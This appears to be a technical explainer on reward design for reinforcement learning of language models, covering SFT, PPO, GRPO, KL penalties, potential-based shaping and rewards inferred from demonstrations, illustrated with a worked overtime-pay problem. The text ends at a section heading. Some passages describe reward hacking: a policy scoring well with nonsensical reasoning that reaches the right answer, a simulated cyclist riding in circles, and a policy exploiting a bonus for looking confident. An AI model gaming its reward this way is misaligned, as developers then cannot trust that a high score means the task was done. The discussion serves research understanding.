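# Rewards from supervised fine-tuning data and dense rewards for credit assignment in language-model reinforcement learning

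## How rewards are used to train language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model on a large amount of text, then usually train it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to copy demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses that a person or a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

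The reward often comes from human judgements or from a verifier, a program that checks whether the answer is correct. It can also come from the demonstrations that the model learned to imitate. Several methods now use this data to score text that no demonstrator wrote.

Rewards also differ in how finely they divide a response. An outcome reward gives the whole response one score, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A dense reward gives a score for each token or step. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each token or step contributed to the result, and it has become harder as responses have grown longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of papers up to July 2026, Zhang (2026) gives the length of a response as about 500 tokens for a grade-school maths problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. Agents that use tools over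 many turns routinely exceed 100,000 tokens.

### A pay calculation with one mistake

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an arithmetic problem. Eliza earns 10 dollars an hour for her first 40 hours each week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. How much did she earn this week if she worked 45 hours?

The correct solution has three steps. Forty hours at $10 is $400, five overtime hours at $12 is $60, and the total is $460. Li and colleagues then edited this solution by hand to introduce an error. Step two now multiplies the five hours by $22, as if the overtime rate were added to the normal one, and gets $110. Step three correctly adds $400 and $110 to get $510.

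The faulty solution therefore contains one bad step, between a sound step and a sound addition. A verifier that compares the last number with 460 returns 0 without identifying the bad step.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning was developed for agents that act in an environment, and researchers apply it to language models by treating each token as an action. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formulation, in which the state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens generated so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending this token to the state gives the next state, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model itself, which has parameters $\theta$ and gives each possible next token a probability. A rollout is a response sampled from the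 policy during training.

In the pay problem, the state just before the mistake consists of the question, the finished first step and the text "5 ×". Whether the model continues with 12 or 22 determines the answer.

SFT needs only the demonstrations and this notation. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

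where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. If the model gives the demonstrated "12" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.11. Every demonstrated token counts equally, whether it is the overtime rate or the word "the". The model also trains only on states that the demonstrator reached. Nothing in the loss tells it what to do after it has itself written "22".

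In RL, the model trains on text it generates itself instead of a demonstrator's text. Each token may receive a reward $r_t$, and the return from position $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{T-1}$ for a response of $T$ tokens. Many other applications of RL discount later rewards, multiplying $r_{t+k}$ by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma < 1$. Work on language models commonly sets $\gamma = 1$, so a reward counts the same however late it comes. With an outcome reward, all the $r_t$ are zero except the last, so every token has the same return.

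Training follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected return fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts}}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; A(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The factor $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than a baseline expectation. The update makes the token more likely in that state if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative, and a larger magnitude of $A$ gives a larger update.

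*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, writes SFT and the RL methods as one formula with different settings. Each method raises or lowers the log-probability of tokens, and a coefficient sets the direction and strength of the change. In SFT, the text comes from the demonstrations and the coefficient is always 1, whereas in RL the policy generates the text and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be negative.

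### Where the advantage comes from

When returns are undiscounted, the advantage is $A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. The value $V(s)$ is the average return the current policy will collect if it continues writing from state $s$. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that the final answer will be correct.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy solves the pay problem half the time from the bare question. After a sound first step its chance is 0.60. A sound second step lifts that to 0.95, and the step with 22 in it drops the chance to 0.05, since the model may still notice the mistake. Treating each step as one action gives these advantages:

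| Step | Value before | Correct solution: advantage | Faulty solution: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: 40 × 10 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Two: 5 × 12, or 5 × 22 | 0.60 | +0.35 | −0.55 |
| Three: the addition | 0.95, or 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

This would be good credit assignment, because the first step gets the same small credit in both solutions and the mistake gets almost all the blame. But nobody knows the true values, and the common training algorithms differ mainly in what they use instead.

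Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second network, called the critic or value network, to predict the return that follows each position. Developers often initialise the critic from the SFT model, replacing the part that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number. They train it alongside the policy to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the actual returns. PPO then uses these predictions to compute advantages.

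PPO also limits how far each batch of rollouts can move the policy. It compares the token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the snapshot that wrote the rollout, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

The clip function limits the ratio to the range between the two bounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent.

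The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* also points out that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to learn accurate values for all the earlier tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that critics barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps in mathematical reasoning.

### Comparing answers within a group

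*DeepSeekMath* introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts, and the group's own average reward serves as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and std is the standard deviation. The right-hand side does not contain $t$, so every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. The objective keeps PPO's clipping. In the original paper, the $r_i$ came from a trained reward model, a network that scores responses. More recent work often uses a verifier instead. In the version stated in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the verifier gives 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 for anything else.

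Take four rollouts on the pay problem, two that reach 460 and two that reach 510. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.5}{0.5} = +1, \quad +1, \quad \frac{0-0.5}{0.5} = -1, \quad -1.$$

(Software that computes the sample standard deviation, dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$, gets 0.577 and advantages of about ±0.87. The signs and the pattern are the same.)

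After division by the standard deviation, a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, for example, the correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, even if individual responses were instructive.

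GRPO mainly saves memory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts two sets of model weights for GRPO and three for PPO. It also notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on comparison with the other answers. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. Its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems.

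In a faulty rollout, the outcome reward gives every token −1. The correct first step, "40 × 10 = 400", receives the same per-token penalty as the step with the erroneous 22, and so does the sound addition at the end.

With enough samples, the uniform advantage can still single out the error. If all four rollouts open with the same first step, that step receives +1, +1, −1 and −1, which cancel if the rollouts are equally long, since the objective averages over the tokens of each. The 22 occurs only in the failed rollouts, so it receives only −1. But the cancellation relies on the same sound step appearing in both good and bad rollouts. Over thousands of tokens of reasoning, hardly any passage recurs word for word, so a good step in a failed rollout receives the full penalty with little to offset it. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter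 responses, which seems about right.

### Keeping the policy near a reference

Any computable reward is a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can raise its reward without doing the intended task better. This is called reward hacking. For example, a verifier that checks only the final number gives full reward to nonsensical reasoning that ends in the correct answer. The weaknesses of a learned reward model are harder to list in advance.

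The usual precaution is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, which is usually the SFT model from which RL began. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

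with $\beta$ setting the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

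The best policy $\pi^*$ is proportional to the reference policy times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$ for a single prompt $x$. The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is largest at $\pi = \pi^*$.

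Suppose the reference model answers 460 half the time and 510 the other half, with rewards 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives 460 a probability of 73 per cent at $\beta = 1$, 88 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.99 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$. A response that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. If the reference model produces the only correct response one time in a million, even $\beta = 0.1$ raises its probability to only about 2 per cent.

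One finding in *DeepSeekMath* fits the view that RL reweights what the model could already write. After GRPO, majority votes over several samples became more accurate, but the chance that at least one sample was correct did not rise. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from one recipe on one 7-billion-parameter model in early 2024.

The solution also runs backwards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, gives the rearranged form:

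$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

If a policy is optimal for some unknown reward, we can compute that reward from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a response, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, and also when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

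Implementations differ in where they apply the KL penalty. PPO traditionally subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at each token, which makes the penalty a kind of dense reward. GRPO as first published adds the penalty to the loss and does not change the advantages. Some later versions omit the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does.

### Adding rewards along the way

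Rewarding progress can help when one score at the end is too coarse, but it can easily encourage unintended behaviour. In an early experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the failure with a small numerical example. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. An agent that repeats the round trip forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. The original sparse reward did not allow this kind of reward hacking.

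The repair is to charge for going back exactly what going forward paid. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to each step's reward the change in potential:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

With the bonus in this form, the move back reduces the total reward by 1 + 3 = 4. The round trip therefore loses 2, as it did without the bonus, and circling no longer increases the total reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that bonuses of this form, called potential-based shaping, leave the best policy unchanged. They also showed that no other form of additive bonus guarantees this when nothing else is known about the task.

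For undiscounted text generation the proof takes a few lines. Add up the extra rewards over a whole response:

$$\big[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

When the shaping terms are summed over a response, every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the final potential minus the initial one remains. If the potential of every finished response is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. Since $s_0$ is the prompt, shaping changes the return of every response to that prompt by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of responses and the best policy unchanged. This still holds with the KL penalty because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy.

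The invented values for the pay problem make a good potential. $\Phi$ is then 0.50 at the prompt, 0.60 after step one, 0.95 (correct solution) or 0.05 (faulty solution) after step two, and zero at the end. The correct solution receives +0.10, +0.35 and +0.05, where the last number includes its final reward of 1. The faulty one receives +0.10, −0.55 and −0.05. The totals are +0.5 and −0.5, which differ by 1, as they did under the outcome reward. The step rewards match the advantages in the table above because the advantage measures changes in value. Klassen notes that the value of a state under the best policy would be the ideal potential, since it makes learning easy.

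This guarantee requires all finished responses to have the same potential. Otherwise, the shaping rewards raise some responses' totals more than others. For example, leaving $\Phi$ at 0.9 for confident-looking final answers and lower for others adds a bonus for looking confident, which the policy can exploit. The theorem also covers only the optimal policy, and a poorly chosen potential can slow training toward it. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) makes this point about hand-designed potentials, which require knowledge of the task, and proposes using the agent's running value estimate as the potential instead.

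### Two separate questions

Designers of such a training run must choose where the reward comes from and, separately, how finely to assign it. The reward can come from a verifier, a model of human preferences, or demonstrations, from which inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour near-optimal. It can be assigned per response, per step or per token, and almost any source can be used at any of these levels. For example, a verifier's single score can be turned into step-level credit by having the policy complete the same partial solution many times and counting the successes. Token-level rewards can also be summed and given once at the end of the response.

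Papers often change both the source of the reward and its granularity, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the results. *DeepSeekMath* found that rewarding each step beat rewarding the whole answer on two benchmarks, but the step scores came from a different source, a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. Li and colleagues changed only the granularity. They computed one reward from demonstrations and either gave it token by token or summed it and gave the total at the last token. Models trained with the token-by-token reward had higher win rates against the SFT model than those trained with the summed reward, on all three head-to-head benchmarks and with all four base models tested. The difference ranged from 0.6 to 14.4 percentage points, with another language model as the judge.

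## What demonstrations can tell us about a reward

SFT gives the model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, such as the "5 × 22" in the pay problem. A reward can in principle score any text, including text with those mistakes, so training can cover the states the model itself reaches.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. If a model errs on 0.1 per cent of tokens while it follows the expert's path, and never recovers after its first error, it makes about 5 errors on average in a 100-token response, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately. Without recovery, the average number of errors grows roughly with the square of the response length. In their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give this quadratic growth as a reason to infer a reward. They also report a recent analysis in which a policy that minimises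 the SFT loss exactly does not deteriorate on long tasks. But nobody can minimise the loss of a large network exactly, and they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance.

Training a model on its own text also helps less when mistakes are permanent. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy task in which 10 per cent of an agent's moves went wrong. When the agent could return from a wrong move, training on its own behaviour as well as the demonstrations raised the success rate by over 11 per cent. When it could not return, the difference was within the margin of error. A language model resembles the agent that cannot return, because it can only append tokens, but it can also write that the last step was wrong and redo it, so the result without returns probably understates the benefit for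 long reasoning.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Without further assumptions, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has useless solutions. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes instead that the expert chooses at random but favours actions that lead to more reward. For text without discounting, this gives three equations:

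$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the model appends token $a$, and $Q$ is the reward for that token plus the value of what follows. The "soft" value $V$ is the average return from the previous section plus a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices. A finished response has a value of zero. With this bonus, zero reward is consistent only with a writer who produces every possible response equally often.

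Suppose the expert writes "12" after "5 ×" 90 per cent of the time and "22" the other 10 per cent. The values of $Q$ for "12" and "22" must then differ by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Different rewards can produce this gap and predict exactly the same behaviour. One subtracts 2.2 as soon as the expert writes "22", while another subtracts 2.2 only at the last token of every response that contains the mistake.

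The two rewards differ by potential-based shaping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that shaping shifts all the scores at a state by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities and the likelihood of the data unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed environment, the ambiguity in the reward consists of shaping and arbitrary changes to the reward for behaviour with zero probability.

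More varied evidence can reduce the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing agents with different discount rates or different transition rules can determine the reward up to a constant. In text, the transition rules don't vary, since appending a token works the same way for every writer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) mentions another remedy, which is to fix the reward of one "anchor" action, but nobody knows the true reward of even one token in each state.

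Under the maximum-entropy assumption, the total reward of a response $y$ is $\log \pi_E(y\mid x)$ plus a constant for the prompt, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. Any two ways of dividing that total over the tokens differ only by shaping. The potential $\Phi(s)$ is the difference between the two running totals at state $s$, which is zero at the prompt and at the end. Even unlimited demonstrations therefore cannot determine how to divide the reward among tokens, so the designer has to choose.

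When returns are undiscounted, including the rewards collected before a token in that token's return does not change the expected policy gradient. Those rewards depend only on the state, so they act as a baseline. Including them can still change how noisy the gradient estimates are.

### Two directions of imitation

SFT can also be seen as reducing the distance between two distributions over responses. For one prompt, the forward KL divergence from the expert to the policy is

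$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_E\,\|\,\pi] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi_E(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The policy $\pi$ does not affect the first term, and the second, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss. Minimising the whole expression is therefore equivalent to minimising the SFT loss. Sun (2024) sets this out in the working notes *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

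The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_E] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_E(y\mid x)\big].$$

The KL penalty in RL has this form, with the reference model in place of the expert. To imitate an expert this way, the developer needs the expert's probability for each sample from the policy. Demonstrations don't include these probabilities, so Sun trains a classifier to tell the policy's text from the expert's.

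The direction matters when the model cannot match the expert exactly. Take an expert who alternates between short and long solutions and almost never writes a garbled mixture of the two. The numbers here are invented:

| | Short | Long | Garbled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% | | |
| Spread-out model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| Narrow model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

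Minimizing forward KL selects the spread-out model, even though it writes nonsense a third of the time, because the narrow model gives so little probability to the expert's long solutions. Researchers call this tendency mass-covering. Minimizing reverse KL selects the narrow model, a tendency they call mode-seeking. A model flexible enough to copy the expert perfectly would bring both divergences to zero. Sun concludes that SFT suits closed-ended tasks better than open-ended ones. Zeng and colleagues recommend mode-seeking for imitating only some aspects of the demonstrations.

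Sun also derives that if the forward KL compares state–action pairs instead of complete responses, it gives SFT with token weights that decrease along the response. A token halfway through counts half as much as the first. Early tokens count more because they determine which states come later.

### Reading the logits as values

Li and colleagues go further and claim that SFT already is a form of IRL. The derivation starts from the maximum-entropy objective, which *RIZE* (2025) states with a regulariser $\psi$, a penalty that restrains the reward:

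$$\max_r \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \mathcal{H}(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

$\mathbb{E}_E$ is the average over demonstrations and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's total entropy. The reward should score the expert above the policy, while training the policy narrows this gap and keeps its entropy high.

For a given reward, the policy's best response is the soft-optimal policy above. Its expected reward plus its entropy equals $V(s_0)$, the soft value of the prompt. The objective then becomes

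$$\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big] - \psi(r).$$

Next, rearrange the first soft equation to get $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$, so that any function $Q$ defines a reward. *IQ-Learn* (2021), which introduced inverse soft-Q learning, uses this substitution to search over $Q$ directly, without training a policy against each candidate reward. With $\psi$ set to zero, the objective is

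$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Now add and subtract $V(s_t)$ inside the sum. The differences $V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$ telescope to $V(s_0) - V(s_T)$. The final value is zero and $V(s_0)$ cancels against the last term, which leaves

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \log\pi_Q(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

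This is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and converts the logits to probabilities with the same formula that turns $Q$ into $\pi$. So the logits can serve as $Q$. If "12" has a logit of 3.0, "22" has 0.8 and all other tokens have logits low enough to ignore, then $V$ is 3.1 and the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10.

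The algebra is correct, but SFT doesn't determine the level of the logits, because adding 5 to both raises $V$ by 5 without changing the probabilities. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that the state values read from an SFT model can therefore be arbitrarily wrong. This error carries over to the implied reward, $Q(s,a) - V(s')$.

Any model that turns logits into probabilities this way is also optimal for some reward, even if it writes badly, so the equivalence is not evidence that SFT has found the expert's goal. Zeng and colleagues define IRL as maximising the same likelihood as SFT, with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward. If the reward can be any function, this constraint excludes almost no policies.

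The recovered reward does not improve the model on its own. If we use $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as the reward and keep the entropy bonus that the derivation assumed, the optimal policy is $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ again. Any improvement has to come from something extra, such as a restricted reward model, a regulariser, the policy's own samples or a second model to compare against.

### Do the guarantees hold?

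Li and colleagues support their method with two further results. One bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy:

$$\|\hat r(\pi) - r^\star\| \le \frac{1}{\mu}\,\|\rho_\pi - \rho_E\|_*.$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are occupancies, which for text are the probabilities of reaching each state and writing each token there. The reward $r^\star$ solves the IRL problem, and $\hat r(\pi)$ is the reward that maximises the IRL objective against policy $\pi$. The number $\mu$ measures how strongly the regulariser curves upwards. The proof requires $\mu$ to be positive, which means the regulariser is "strongly convex".

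The SFT equivalence needs the opposite condition, which Li and colleagues describe as a "linear conjugate", with no extra regularisation of the reward. In *IQ-Learn*, the regulariser averages $x - \phi(x)$ over the rewards of demonstrated tokens, for some chosen function $\phi$. Setting $\phi(x) = x$ makes the regulariser zero, so it has no curvature, $\mu$ is zero and the bound is infinite. If the policy differs from the expert at all, some reward scores the expert higher, and scaling up that reward widens the gap without limit. *IQ-Learn* pairs this choice of $\phi$ with a restricted family of rewards, but such a restriction does not supply the curvature either.

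The argument still fails with a strongly convex regulariser, because the training objective is then no longer plain SFT. The proof also assumes that the policy at the solution matches the expert exactly, which forces the slope of $\psi$ to be zero at $r^\star$. With the usual squared penalty, the only such reward is zero, which is consistent only with an expert who picks responses uniformly at random.

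Earlier theory explains the conflict. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) shows that a constant regulariser gives exact matching with the expert. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) restates the general result, in which the policy trades off mismatch with the expert against its own entropy. A corrected bound would use the distance from $\pi$ to the policy this trade-off produces rather than to the expert. It would still apply only to $\hat r(\pi)$, whereas Li and colleagues compute their reward from the log-probabilities of two SFT checkpoints.

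The other result concerns improvement. If training raises the expected total of the proxy reward $\hat r$ by $m$, then the expected total of the true reward $r$ rises by at least

$$m - 2H\,\|r - \hat r\|_\infty,$$

where $H$ is the maximum length and the last factor is the largest error on any token in any state. This inequality is valid, but it says little about long outputs. With 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.1, the loss term is $2 \times 500 \times 0.1 = 100$. The proxy reward would have to rise by more than 0.2 per token before the bound promised any true improvement.

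Assuming an error of 0.1 is also optimistic. The error is the maximum over every token in the vocabulary, including implausible ones, and log-probabilities have no lower limit. Suppose the true reward is the expert's log-probability and the proxy is a model's. If the expert gives a single token a probability of one in a million and the model gives it one in a billion, the largest error becomes 6.9 and the loss term is about 6,900. The method did beat SFT in Li and colleagues' experiments, but these theorems do not explain why.

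### Regularising the implied reward

Wulfmeier and colleagues keep the regulariser and accept that the result differs from SFT. With a squared penalty, their version of inverse soft-Q learning minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\lambda\big(V(s_t) + \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)^2 - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The last term is the SFT loss, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain SFT. Since $V + \log\pi = Q$, the bracketed expression is the implied reward of the demonstrated token. RL researchers call such a difference between successive values a temporal difference.

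Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the bracket is zero at every position of a demonstration. Working back from the end, we find that $V(s_t)$ equals the sum of $-\log\pi$ over the remaining tokens. If two tokens remain, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, then $V = 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80$. The penalty therefore trains the network to use the level of its logits, which SFT leaves unused, to predict how surprising the rest of the demonstration will be. This ties each position to later ones, but it does not reveal the expert's true reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that many rewards fit equally well and only the regulariser determines which one is selected. The selected reward therefore reflects the form of the penalty.

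The experiments used Google's T5 and PaLM 2 models, which are small by current standards. The regularised method gave modest gains over SFT in task performance and larger gains in output diversity. On English-to-German translation, the setting that scored best on development data raised the test score from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On the smallest subset of a news-summary dataset, the SFT model overfitted and got worse with further training, while the regularised model did not.

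The method needs no samples from the policy. One update of the largest T5 model took 1,355 milliseconds, compared with 1,031 for SFT, and sampling would have added about 1,800. In a test on grade-school maths, adding the policy's own samples barely raised accuracy but clearly increased diversity. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not establish whether that diversity helps later RL.

They also checked whether the implied rewards track quality. They added up the rewards for each response the model generated, then computed the rank correlation between these totals and the task's usual metric. The regularised model in this test also trained on some of its own samples.

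| Task and metric | Regularised model | Plain SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Grade-school maths, accuracy without a calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The plain SFT column is evidence against reading a reward directly from the logits. It may overstate the problem, because the totals include an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which would cancel in a comparison of responses to the same prompt. The regularised model does best on ROUGE and BLEU, which measure word overlap with a reference text. The correlation is weak on maths, where the metric is whether the final answer is correct. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the metric, which ignores everything before the final number. They did not train a policy with these rewards.

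### How bad is an alternative that nobody demonstrated?

A typical dataset has one response per prompt. The pay-problem demonstration has "12" after "5 ×", but an expert might equally have written "(1.2 × 10)" there. The data contains neither this harmless alternative nor the mistaken "22", and the SFT loss treats both as tokens other than the demonstrated one. If the model gives the harmless version a higher probability than the mistake, the difference comes from pretraining or other demonstrations. This is a practical case of the result in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* about behaviour with zero probability. The missing information matters more in RL, because the policy will sample text that no expert wrote and train on whatever score it gets.

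Demonstrations also reflect both the merit of a choice and the expert's habits. Suppose the expert opens the last line with "Total earnings" 90 per cent of the time and "In total" the other 10 per cent. Because these frequencies match those of 12 and 22, maximum-entropy IRL infers the same reward gap of 2.2, even though only the choice between 12 and 22 affects whether the answer is right. More demonstrations from the same expert would only make both estimates more precise. Distinguishing correctness from taste requires outside information, such as a verifier that accepts either phrase and rejects 510, or a person who compares the two versions directly.

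## Rewards from the ratio of two models' probabilities

With an entropy bonus, a reward made of the SFT model's own log-probabilities leads straight back to the SFT model. The cheapest remedy is to compare it with a second model that already exists, such as an earlier checkpoint of the same fine-tuning run or the pretrained model it started from. The log-ratio reward of a token is its log-probability under the SFT model minus its log-probability under this baseline model $\pi_b$:

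$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_b(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Suppose that after "5 ×" in the pay problem, the SFT model gives "12" a probability of 0.9 and "22" a probability of 0.05, while the baseline gives them 0.6 and 0.2. Then "12" gets a reward of log(0.9/0.6) = +0.41 and "22" gets log(0.05/0.2) = −1.39. A token gets zero reward if both models give it the same probability, so the routine words of a response get rewards close to zero.

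### The procedure

Li and colleagues call their version Dense-Path REINFORCE. It requires demonstrations, a set of prompts, and enough memory to hold two frozen models in addition to the one being trained. The two frozen models must split text into the same tokens, as checkpoints of the same model do.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the demonstrations and save a checkpoint halfway through.
2. Freeze the final SFT model and the halfway checkpoint. Start the policy as a copy of the final SFT model.
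3. Sample a response from the policy for each prompt in a batch.
4. Run both frozen models over each response and subtract their log-probabilities at every token.
5. For each token, add up the rewards from there to the end of the response. This is the return $G_t$.
6. Update the policy with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which puts $G_t$ where PPO would put an advantage computed with a critic. Go back to step 3.

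The method does not require training a reward model or a critic. It also does not require reference answers for the prompts in step 3, so the RL stage can use prompts that the demonstrations do not cover.

### How the reward affects length

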